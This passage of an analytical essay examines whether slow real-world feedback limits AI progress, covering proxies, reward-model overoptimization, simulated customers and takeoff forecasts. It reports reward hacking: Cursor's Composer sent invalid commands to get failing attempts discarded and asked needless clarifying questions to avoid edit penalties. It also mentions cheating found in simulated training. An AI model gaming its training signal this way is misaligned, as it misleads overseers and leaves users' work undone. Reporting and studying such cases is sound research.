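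If results took 90 days, 1,024 rounds would take about 252 years, while four would take about one. This is the best evidence that copies could make up for slow feedback, but the method has been shown to work only on mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. The base model could also solve enough of the problems from the start to provide useful examples in the first round. If every copy failed in the first 90 days of a real project, the model would have little to learn from in the stored results.

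In 2025, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, set out the case for and against RL on tasks requiring 1 million to 100 million tokens, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for the mathematics and coding problems of the time. Algorithms would have to learn from old attempts as they arrive and work out which of millions of tokens led to success. Lambert thought both might be possible. In mathematics and coding, scoring only the final result had worked better than scoring intermediate steps, which many researchers had expected to be necessary. RL also suits computing spread across several data centres, because the machines making attempts and the machines updating the model don't need to communicate as often as in pre-training.

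However, Lambert pointed out that successful agents may not have learned from long tasks. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, seems to have practised shorter tasks and combined those skills when given a longer one. Retries and parallel attempts have also made RL work elsewhere, and harder problems tend to allow fewer of both. He leaned slightly towards pessimism, partly because end-to-end RL wasn't the leading method in complex robotics.

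The μ-GRPO result strengthens the case for learning from old data. It provides much less evidence about how to identify the useful actions in a project lasting months, because the mathematics responses it is based on were far shorter.

### Where extra copies add little

Some decisions allow only one option to be tried at a time. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy. Ten thousand copies could analyse the decision, but they would see the effect of only one rate. If the effect took a year to measure, they would get ten results in a decade.

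Copies can also work on separate projects and still get nearly the same information. If 10,000 copies each run a shop in the same country, a recession will affect all of them. When any two results have a correlation of r, averaging n of them is only as informative as averaging this many independent results:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.01 between shops, 10,000 shops provide as much information as 99 independent ones, and a million provide as much as 100. Similarly, Li and colleagues at Tencent point out that larger batches of training data stop reducing the noise when examples are correlated or conditions keep changing.

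Copies that trade in the same market may change the market they are trying to learn about. A strategy that makes money for one copy might lose money when 10,000 copies use it, because their orders move the price. A test with one copy would not reveal that loss, so all 10,000 would have to try the strategy together, and that would produce only one result.

Testing different versions in different places at the same time can help. Fifty states could try 50 versions of a tax policy in the same year, and a company could charge different prices in different cities. But companies and workers can move between states, and customers can compare prices, so the results may not show what would happen if every place had the same policy or price.

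## Can quick measures stand in for slow outcomes?

A developer that can't wait for results can score its model on a proxy, which is something it can measure sooner. Suppose training and release take one day. An outcome that takes 90 days to measure then allows four cycles a year, while a proxy that takes two days allows about 122. But the proxy may reward the wrong actions. Even a proxy that predicts the outcome well at first can stop doing so after a model has trained on it for long enough.

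### Predicting nine years from six quarters

Economists have the same problem when they evaluate schools or job training. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-term outcome, S stands for the early measures, and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The method has three steps:

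1. Researchers take a group whose long-term outcomes they already have and work out how S and X predict Y.
2. They run an experiment on other people and use those early measures to predict everyone's long-term outcome.
3. They subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average for the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

The main assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. Smaller classes could violate it by building social skills that raise later earnings but don't show up in test scores. The method also requires comparability, meaning that the early measures predict the outcome the same way in both groups.

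Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people had access to the programme and 1,040 did not. Access raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years (36 quarters). The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from the first few quarters, using an index built from data on 13,725 people at three other sites.

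| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The early effect alone would have overstated that result by 83%, because the programme's advantage faded. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year estimate, although the paper's abstract reports a reduction of only 35%.

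If officials revised the programme after each result, waiting 18 months instead of nine years would let them revise it six times in nine years instead of once. However, nobody can build the index until long-term outcomes are available. The other three sites ran their trials at about the same time as Riverside, so their nine-year results would have come too late to help. Officials would need data from an older programme, and the job market may have changed since then. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

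The paper's checks gave mixed results. With six quarters of data, the early measures explained nearly all of the programme's effect, as surrogacy requires. The comparability assumption failed because people in Riverside had somewhat different outcomes from similar people elsewhere, though the estimate was still close to the actual effect. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data would be consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Researchers can test that assumption directly only once they have the long-term results, so they have to rely on it without a direct test when the index would save them the most time.

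Companies use similar methods. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, an index gave estimates indistinguishable from the true effect on 18-month revenue. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a simpler method, the "autosurrogate", which takes the short-run effect on a metric and may multiply it by a conversion factor. For GAIN, the correct factor would have been 1.3 after one quarter and 0.55 after six quarters.

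A proxy can also improve while the long-term outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement but makes users less likely to stay in the long run.

### Podcasts that listeners return to

Spotify wants to recommend new podcasts that people will keep listening to. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) scored each recommendation by the number of days a user listened to the show in the 59 days after discovering it, so the full score takes about two months.

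The system updates its forecasts every day while it waits. It first learned from 200 older shows how listening on one day predicts listening on later days. For each new show, it then forecasts the average score and how uncertain that forecast is. It randomly draws one plausible score for each show and recommends the show with the highest. Shows with uncertain forecasts therefore still get recommended sometimes, while clearly worse ones soon stop being recommended.

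The researchers tested this on recorded listening data from 200 other shows, over 180 simulated days:

| Feedback used | Result |
|---|---|
| Full score, after 60 days | Uninformed choices for the first 60 days and poor results |
| Whether the user listened on day two | About as good as daily forecasts for a month, then little further improvement |
| Forecasts updated daily | Closest to the ideal |
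| Full score, available immediately | Best, but impossible in practice |

The day-two proxy gave results quickly, but the system soon settled on a few shows that weren't the best. Waiting a little longer would have helped a lot, because with enough listeners, eight days of data explain half of the variation in shows' average scores, and a month of data explains 95%. An eight-day wait allows about 45 rounds a year, while waiting for the full score allows six.

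Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a longer *Impatient Bandits* paper, show that the benefit depends on how much information the early signals contain about the final result. If the signals contain none, the method's performance guarantee is no better than the usual one for delayed feedback. Zhang and colleagues report large benefits in a live test at Spotify and say the company now uses the method in its recommendations.

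Podcasts suit this method well because each day of listening counts towards the final score. But a business customer might give no sign of leaving until the contract ends. The system also chose from a fixed list of shows, while a language model can produce a wide range of responses, including many that score well on a proxy without being good.

### What happens when a model trains on a proxy

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model (a model that scores responses) with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Smaller reward models learned to imitate its judgements and served as proxies. The researchers then trained language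 models to score well on the proxies and checked what happened to the true score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

- **R** is the true score, which starts at zero.
- **d** is how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's responses have changed.
- **α** sets how much the true score gains from training on the proxy.
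- **β** sets how quickly the proxy becomes misleading as the model moves away from its starting point.
- **log** is the natural logarithm.

The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example:

| Distance d | True score R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | −0.32 |

Training from a distance of 2.72 to a distance of 6 erases more than half of the gain, and by 8 the model is worse than when it started. In the experiments, the proxy score generally kept rising, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady improvement.

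Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are usually better in that training data, the proxy may score every longer answer higher. The model then learns to write longer answers, even when the extra text doesn't help.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so they stayed useful for longer. Methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits those methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score.

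The exact curve may not carry over to real outcomes. It is probably inaccurate very close to the starting point, and a model trained to imitate another model may make different mistakes from one trained to imitate people. Gao and colleagues also expected their models to be too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but more capable systems might do so.

### Refreshing the proxy with real data

A developer can collect new judgements on the model's latest responses and train a new proxy. Suppose it divides the training into k equal stretches and starts each with a fresh proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final score becomes:

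R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example above, training to a distance of 6 would give:

| Proxies used | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 4.78 |
| 8 | 6.86 |

Each doubling of the number of proxies adds 2.08, so going from four to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The researchers left this prediction for later work to test, and they expect it to fail when the stretches become very short.

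More recent work measures what extra data adds. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and trained smaller proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain was roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, or d² in the earlier notation. If K isn't the limit, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M and raises the gain by only about 41%. The distance a model can safely move also grows slowly, because K should rise in line with log M.

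This result applies when developers choose the comparisons without knowing which responses are good. A refreshed proxy learns from the improved model's responses, so new data may help more than the same amount of old data. But developers still have to wait for the improved model's real outcomes before each refresh.

### Loopholes in Composer's scoring

Cursor trains Composer on new user responses in every cycle, but the model still learned to exploit the scoring. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

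In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had sent a tool, such as a file reader, an invalid command. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt effectively scores 0, an invalid command is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Cursor doesn't explain in its account how staff discovered the problem.

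In the second case, part of the score depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring to stabilise the behaviour.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, they write, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, while real users notice when their work isn't done. They add that a higher score must mean a better model if the score captures what users want, but both loopholes existed because the score did not.

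The two cases do little to support the claim that users expose cheating. Users presumably saw the broken commands, but Cursor's software discarded the evidence before it could affect training. Monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and a developer could monitor the same statistic in a simulation. Researchers have also caught cheating in simulated training, as with the shuffled answer files in the *Frontis-MA1* project.

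One advantage of live use is that real users react to behaviour that a simulation's designers never thought to check. Cursor's live tests also count messages expressing dissatisfaction, which can rise even when the training score looks good. To test whether live use reveals loopholes sooner, researchers would have to put the same loophole into both kinds of training and compare how long each took to reveal it. But users' reactions within an hour couldn't reveal a fault that appears months later.

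### Code that passes tests but not review

Software tests are among the most common proxies in simulated training. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) claims that human maintainers would reject almost half of the coding solutions that "AI auto-graders" accept. He uses this to argue that AI systems can't detect whether they are improving at real work without access to real results.

The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which used software tests as the grader, not an AI system. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI systems' approval rates by 68%. An approval rate of 34% therefore became a score of 50%.

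After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still have been rejected. On average, test pass rates were 24 percentage points higher than adjusted approval rates. Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

The AI systems had only one attempt and received no feedback, unlike most human programmers. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may differ for current systems. Tests can also reject good work. METR found this in one of the 27 issues it checked, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests written for one change can be too strict for other valid solutions.

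METR's data don't support Reed's further claim that developers can raise scores on this benchmark without getting more code accepted. Approval rates rose too, though about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, and that difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading model at each date. A proxy can greatly overstate how good a system is and still rise as the system improves.

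### When a fast proxy wins

A proxy speeds up progress if the extra cycles make up for the smaller real gain in each one. Let q be the real gain per cycle with the proxy, divided by the gain per cycle with the true measure. For small gains, the proxy wins when:

q > cycle time with the proxy ÷ cycle time with the true measure

Replacing a nine-year wait with an 18-month one speeds up improvement if q is above 1/6, or about 17%. If the proxy takes two days, the outcome takes 90 days, and training and release take one day, q only has to exceed 3/91, or about 3%, so even a poor proxy can lead to faster improvement at first.

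But q falls as the model trains on the proxy. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score rises by 0.5 per unit of distance at d = 1 and by 0.15 at d = 2. Beyond d = 2.72 the true score falls, so faster cycles make the model worse sooner. The developer should switch to the true measure as soon as q drops below the ratio of cycle times, which happens before that point, or refresh the proxy with real results.

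Refreshing keeps the fast cycles useful, but the real results still limit how much they can achieve. If the developer refreshes the proxy four times a year, the updates made after each refresh can add at most 1.36 to the true score, for a maximum of 5.4 a year. Making a million updates between refreshes instead of a hundred would not raise that maximum, but a better proxy would. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the maximum would rise to 7.2, a bigger improvement than a fifth refresh would bring.

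## Do skills learned in simulation carry over to real work?

Simulated training imitates the whole work environment, so a cycle improves real work only to the extent that the skills learned transfer. If each cycle raises performance in the simulator by g, and a share t of that gain carries over, N cycles improve real performance by roughly N × g × t. At R1-Zero's pace, a developer could run nearly 29,000 simulated cycles a year, while Composer can run at most 1,752 live ones. If both kinds of cycle brought the same gain in their own setting, simulation would improve real performance faster whenever t exceeded about 6%.

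But t falls as the model runs out of things to learn from the simulator. Suppose an agent completes 60% of real customer requests. It fails on another 30% because it misuses the company's software, which the simulator reproduces, and on the remaining 10% because customers do things that the simulator leaves out. Simulated practice can raise its success rate to 90% at most. After that, t is zero and more cycles wouldn't help.

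How much a simulator leaves out depends on whether it has to imitate a machine, a user or a whole market. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor find a computer easier to simulate than the person using it, and they consider coding much easier to simulate than robotics.

### Correcting a simulator with real flights

A robot's simulator can model weight, friction or wind incorrectly. Developers often vary these at random during training so the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions, but they can't anticipate everything. They can also use real trials to correct the simulator.

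At the University of Zurich, Ren, Zhu and colleagues did this with a small four-rotor drone, which they describe in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026). The drone had no opponents to race. It followed a fixed path, such as a figure of eight, and tried to fly it faster each time. The researchers first trained it in a simulator based on simple physics, without careful measurements of their particular drone. They then repeated four steps:

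1. The drone flies while a motion-capture system tracks its position and speed.
2. A small neural network learns the difference between the movement the simulator predicted and the movement the drone made.
3. The flight policy practises in the corrected simulator. Each simulated flight starts from a recent real position and stays short, because small prediction errors add up.
4. The system speeds up the planned path if the drone can follow it closely enough, and slows it down if not.

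The correction is an extra term in the equation for the drone's movement:

acceleration = thrust ÷ mass − gravity + learned correction

A similar term corrects the drone's rotation. Each update took about nine seconds of computing. After 12 updates and roughly 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed had risen from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second on a straight course and from 2.2 to 7.2 on the figure of eight. When the researchers added 60 grams to the 192-gram drone or clipped its propellers, it strayed further from its path at first, but one update removed most of the extra error.

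On the project's website, Ren and colleagues also list eleven iterations in which the time for a lap falls from 8.34 to 2.08 seconds. These differ from the real flights in the paper:

| | Real flights in the paper | Iterations on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the policy, including the first | 13 | 11 |
| Final figure-of-eight lap | 2.60 seconds | 2.08 seconds |
| Top speed | 7.2 m/s | 9.9 m/s |

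Probably none of the eleven iterations used a real flight. The researchers calculated that, given the limits on its commands, the drone could not fly the figure of eight in less than 2.24 seconds even under ideal physics. The website calls the run a "training recording" and labels its timeline "sim_time". Every listed lap time is also within 0.02 seconds of 8.34 seconds multiplied by the planned time scale, so these look like planned durations rather than measured lap times. The website's 2.34 seconds for the physical drone fits the same formula, which may be why it is lower than the paper's 2.60 seconds.

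The real flights are still good evidence that a few rounds can correct a simulator. The researchers ran a separate test in simulated wind to see how much the correction contributed. Starting from 2.6 metres per second, the full system reached 6.8, while a version that only sped up the planned path reached 4.7. About half of the full system's gain therefore came from correcting the simulator and starting its practice flights from recent positions.

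The drone needed only 100 seconds of flight partly because it received 50 commands a second, which provided about 5,000 comparisons between prediction and result. The basic physics was also right from the start, so the network had to learn only what was missing. A company may get one reaction from a customer after an hour, and it has no equations that predict customers' behavior the way physics predicts a drone's motion.

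### Simulated customers

Developers who need simulated users usually have a language model play them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models in this role with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In each task, a customer wants something like a return or a different flight, and the agent has to follow the company's rules and make the right changes in the company's database. A program then checks those changes. GPT-5.2 was always the agent, so only the customer varied.

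The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that replaced them, and it reached 77.8% with the most accommodating one. Its failure rate with that model was 22.2% rather than 36.4%, a drop of more than a third. An agent trained with that model would therefore get less practice at the situations in which it fails real customers.

GPT-4o's messages show how a simulated customer can make the work easier:

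| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name. A simulated customer tends to give the full name, email address, order number and date all at once, so the agent doesn't have to work out what to ask. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to complain, while the simulated customer politely tries something else.

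To compare whole simulators, Zhou and colleagues first score each behaviour by how close the model's rate M is to the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The researchers average such scores within each of four groups of behaviours, then average those four results with two other scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match human ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

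Better language models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT series. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. GPT-5.1 also rated conversations too highly. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale, so an agent trained on those ratings would get higher scores than customers would give it.

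One remedy is to correct the simulated customer with real conversations, as the Zurich researchers corrected their drone. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple version on 50 tasks by writing new instructions for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. They leave open whether better instructions could work, and suggest training a simulator on a separate collection of human conversations.

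### Errors in both directions

Simulated customers can also make tasks look harder than they are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each retail task in τ-bench. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

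| Success with the simulated customer | Success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |
| 50% (average of all six levels) | 45.2% |

The overall averages differed by less than five points, but at a given level of difficulty the simulated rate was wrong by 15.1 points on average. A developer who used the simulator to find the agent's weaknesses would sometimes train it on the wrong tasks.

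Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. The agent must have been unlucky on some of the tasks it failed five times out of five, and it would have done better on those in another five attempts even with the same simulated customer. That doesn't explain the gap at 60%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, and luck alone would have moved the result up towards that figure. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could make a large difference.

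The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. With GPT-4o still as the agent, changing the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who upgraded the agent and the simulated customer at the same time could mistake this gain for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulator represented some people better than others. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

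In both studies, people acted out written instructions, so they had less at stake than customers who could lose their own money. Both studies also relied mainly on τ-bench's automatic check, and people often disagreed with its results. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, where much of the interaction is between the agent and the computer.

Neither study measures t, because the researchers tested finished agents and didn't train any. An agent might learn useful habits even from a simulated customer who is unrealistically polite. To measure t, a developer could test an agent with simulated and real customers, train it with simulated ones, test it again with both, and divide the real gain by the simulated gain. If the success rate rose by 20 points with simulated customers and 8 with real ones, t would be 0.4.

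### From one kind of task to another

Even a perfect simulator covers only the tasks its developers put into it, so the value of simulated practice also depends on how much RL on some tasks improves performance on others. DeepSeek-R1, which practised little software engineering, improved much less at repairing software than at mathematics. The two tests are too different for this gap to measure transfer, but we would expect such a gap if practice helped mostly with similar work. In the Sudoku and workflow experiments covered earlier, results on harder tasks were mixed, even though those tasks were only longer versions of the ones in training.

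Reed believes that AI systems become good at whatever they practise. He points to Mechanize's description of its own business, in which an engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model. If RL generalised well, he argues, companies would have shown this by now and wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time. This evidence is indirect, since a company might pay for targeted practice because it works faster, even if general practice also helped.

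A week per failure isn't necessarily slow, either. About 200 engineers could build an environment for each of 10,000 failures in a year. The harder problem for developers is work that nobody knows how to turn into an environment.

### Reed's case for real work

In his May 2026 essay, Reed argues against the idea that AI systems could automate AI research and then become superintelligent at everything else without leaving the data centre. He gives three reasons for thinking they would lack the means to practise most jobs.

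Most work leaves no record of how people do it. Programmers leave behind code, so a model that learns to predict code learns a large part of the job. For negotiating with investors or running a company, the internet has mostly advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. He tests the idea with the card game Dominion. People have written plenty of strategy advice about it, and Claude can write about it convincingly, but in his experience Claude doesn't play it very well. More efficient learning, even from a thousand times fewer examples, wouldn't solve this problem if no relevant examples exist.

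AI researchers in a data centre also couldn't tell whether a new model was better at a job they had no access to. They could write a test of restaurant management, but would have no restaurant to check it against. Automatic graders can depart far from human judgement even in coding, where the work is easy to inspect, as the previous section discussed.

Reed's last reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some data exist only after people act. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers prefer to buy, and they may not know what they prefer until they see the product. No simulator can copy those choices from existing records. Reed credits the idea to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who argued that markets bring together knowledge no central planner has. He also notes that tasks may change as businesses adopt AI, so a simulator built from last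 year's work could be out of date.

Human managers can't see how customers will react to a new product before its launch either, and some still do much better than others. The lack of market data therefore limits how far an AI system could surpass people without doing real work, but wouldn't by itself stop it from matching them. However, people have years of experience with earlier products and customers, which is the kind of practice Reed thinks AI systems lack.

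### Networks and learning algorithms

In a 2026 article for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson considers the same objection without mentioning Reed. He agrees that trained networks transfer badly, calling generalisation from RL "fairly limited". He thinks this could delay the automation of AI research, because companies might need practice data for most parts of a researcher's job.

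His answer is that AI systems wouldn't have to take a network trained in the data centre and put it straight to work. Once they had automated AI research, they could design a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and then use it to learn each real job from data that he thinks companies could gather in months. What has to transfer from simulation is the algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into skill. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can train another network for Go. Davidson gives three examples:

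| What transferred | Where it started | Where it also worked |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's learning algorithm | Go | Chess |
| The Transformer, the network design behind language models | Text | Images, sound, controlling robots |
| The human ability to learn | Hunting on the savanna | Theoretical physics, medicine |

These examples support his distinction, but they are all famous successes. Researchers have much less reason to remember an algorithm that worked on one task and failed elsewhere. AlphaZero's two games have exact rules and a clear winner, so it could practise both in a perfect simulator. Its success is weak evidence about jobs that have no such simulator. The Transformer did work in very different fields, but researchers had real images and recordings to train and test it on.

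Reed had considered a similar idea in his essay. He doubts that AI researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on, which he argues evolution had. Davidson draws the opposite conclusion from evolution. Human learning works for physics even though natural selection never tested it there, and AI companies could deliberately test how well their algorithms carry over. They could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then try it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. They would also have some real tasks to check it on, including their own AI research.

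With those checks, the disagreement is about how many real tasks a company would need and how long each would take. Suppose one algorithm produces models that succeed at 70% of new jobs and another produces models that succeed at 60%. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need to test each algorithm on about 350 jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could run all 700 jobs at once, but if results took 90 days, it could make only four comparisons in a row each year, even if the models learned the jobs instantly. That might be plenty if digital tests had already narrowed a thousand candidates down to two good ones, but if those tests favoured the wrong kind of algorithm, the company would have only four chances a year to discover the mistake.

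A better algorithm also can't make customers react sooner. If it cut the number of 90-day rounds needed to learn a job from 1,000 to ten, learning would take two and a half years instead of about 246, but that would still be much slower than practice in a data centre.

### What researchers could test now

The claim that learning algorithms transfer is the easiest to test. Researchers could choose an algorithm using only coding and mathematics, stop adjusting it, and compare it with older algorithms on other kinds of work. If its advantage disappeared on unfamiliar accounting software, that would seriously weaken Davidson's argument, well before anyone tried the algorithm in a factory. If it kept most of its advantage across many such tests, Reed's doubt about selecting algorithms would be much weaker. Neither result would show whether AI systems can invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently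 as humans do, which Davidson expects but nobody has yet demonstrated.

Researchers can test part of Reed's market argument too. A company could use a simulator to forecast how customers and competitors will respond to a new product or a price change, then compare the forecast with what happens. Simulated customers don't yet behave much like people even in simple tasks such as returning an order, so using them to forecast a new market looks difficult. But their errors in Seshadri and colleagues' study were much smaller for the overall average than at particular levels of difficulty, and many business decisions depend on averages. A simulator might therefore be good enough for setting a price but still be a poor place to learn how to deal with an angry customer.

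## What do takeoff and timeline forecasts assume about learning cycles?

Anyone who predicts when AI systems will do most jobs has to assume something about how the systems will learn those jobs. Forecasters usually give a date and an argument for it, but few state how long a learning cycle will take or how well practice will transfer. Some of the assumptions described here are therefore inferences from what they wrote.

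### One model learning every job

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he would take an even bet that by 2028 an AI system could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices. He would take the same bet that by 2032 AI could learn white-collar work on the job as easily and quickly as a person. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

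Patel expects the second ability to matter far more, because copies of a model can pool what they learn in different jobs. He thinks a model that did this might quickly become superintelligent without further progress in algorithms. If AI progress stopped before then, he would expect less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear, even if companies collected more data about each job.

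Patel's example implies very few learning cycles. If a show publishes one episode a week, its editor sees the audience react 26 times in six months, while R1-Zero went through 650 update cycles in eight days of training. Patel's forecast therefore depends on a large gain from each cycle but doesn't require fast ones. He reached 2032 by a rough analogy with GPT-1, which had come out only seven years before he made the forecast.

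He doesn't explain how the copies would merge their knowledge. Editors working for different shows could share what they learn about software or sound, but one audience may like the fast cuts that another hates, so some of each copy's experience would have to stay separate. Ryan Greenblatt replied that progress might also be slower if such efficient learning took a lot of computation.

### Weekly, then daily updates

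Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He disagreed with Patel mainly about AI learning on the job, which he gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected a "superhuman coder" in about early 2028, meaning a system that matches a leading AI company's best engineer at any coding task but is much faster and cheaper. He thought research would then speed up so much that an advance that might otherwise take until 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

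Kokotajlo also thinks companies can start without a breakthrough. They could add a round of training every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work. That would be 52 and then 365 updates a year. Cursor can already replace Composer's weights more often than that, so the frequency is the least demanding part of his forecast. The forecast also requires the model to learn something useful about a wide range of jobs from each update, which is harder.

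*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes this process at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain begins updating its model, Agent-2, every day with data that the previous day's version produced. The model practises on video games, coding and research tasks, and OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Progress then speeds up:

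| Milestone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Superhuman at all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 |
| Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
| Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The forecast behind these dates doesn't count learning cycles. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would take without AI, then divide by how much AI speeds up their work. They estimate 3.5 years, or 42 months, for the step from March to August. The speed-up grows from 5 to 25 times along the way. If x is the fraction of the step completed, the time needed is:

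42 × ∫₀¹ dx ÷ (5 × 5^x) ≈ 4.2 months

This agrees with their median of about four months, and the scenario allows five.

The speed-up includes the time experiments take. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a later model, Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to 15 million researchers. Algorithms still improve only about 50 times as fast as they would with humans alone, because there aren't enough chips to run all the experiments.

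Slow feedback plays a smaller part in the scenario, where it makes "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, harder to train than coding. OpenBrain responds by giving groups of a thousand copies of its AI a few hundred chips and a research problem, then scoring the results. Agent-4 trains mostly in simulations, but also on some real AI research.

The last milestone covers every cognitive task, including running a business. If each result takes 90 days, only three could arrive one after another between March and December 2027. The scenario must therefore assume that skills from simulation and AI research carry over to other work, or that the model can learn an unfamiliar job in a few rounds. In September, Agent-4 still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as the brain, so the scenario doesn't assume that AI has matched the brain's efficiency by then.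 The forecasters think progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they describe. At a fifth of the speed, there would be time for about 15 results.

### A learner without experience

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel in November 2025 that he expects a system that learns as well as a person, and later becomes superhuman, within five to 20 years (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. The company would release the system before it had mastered any such job, and it would learn by trial and error at work.

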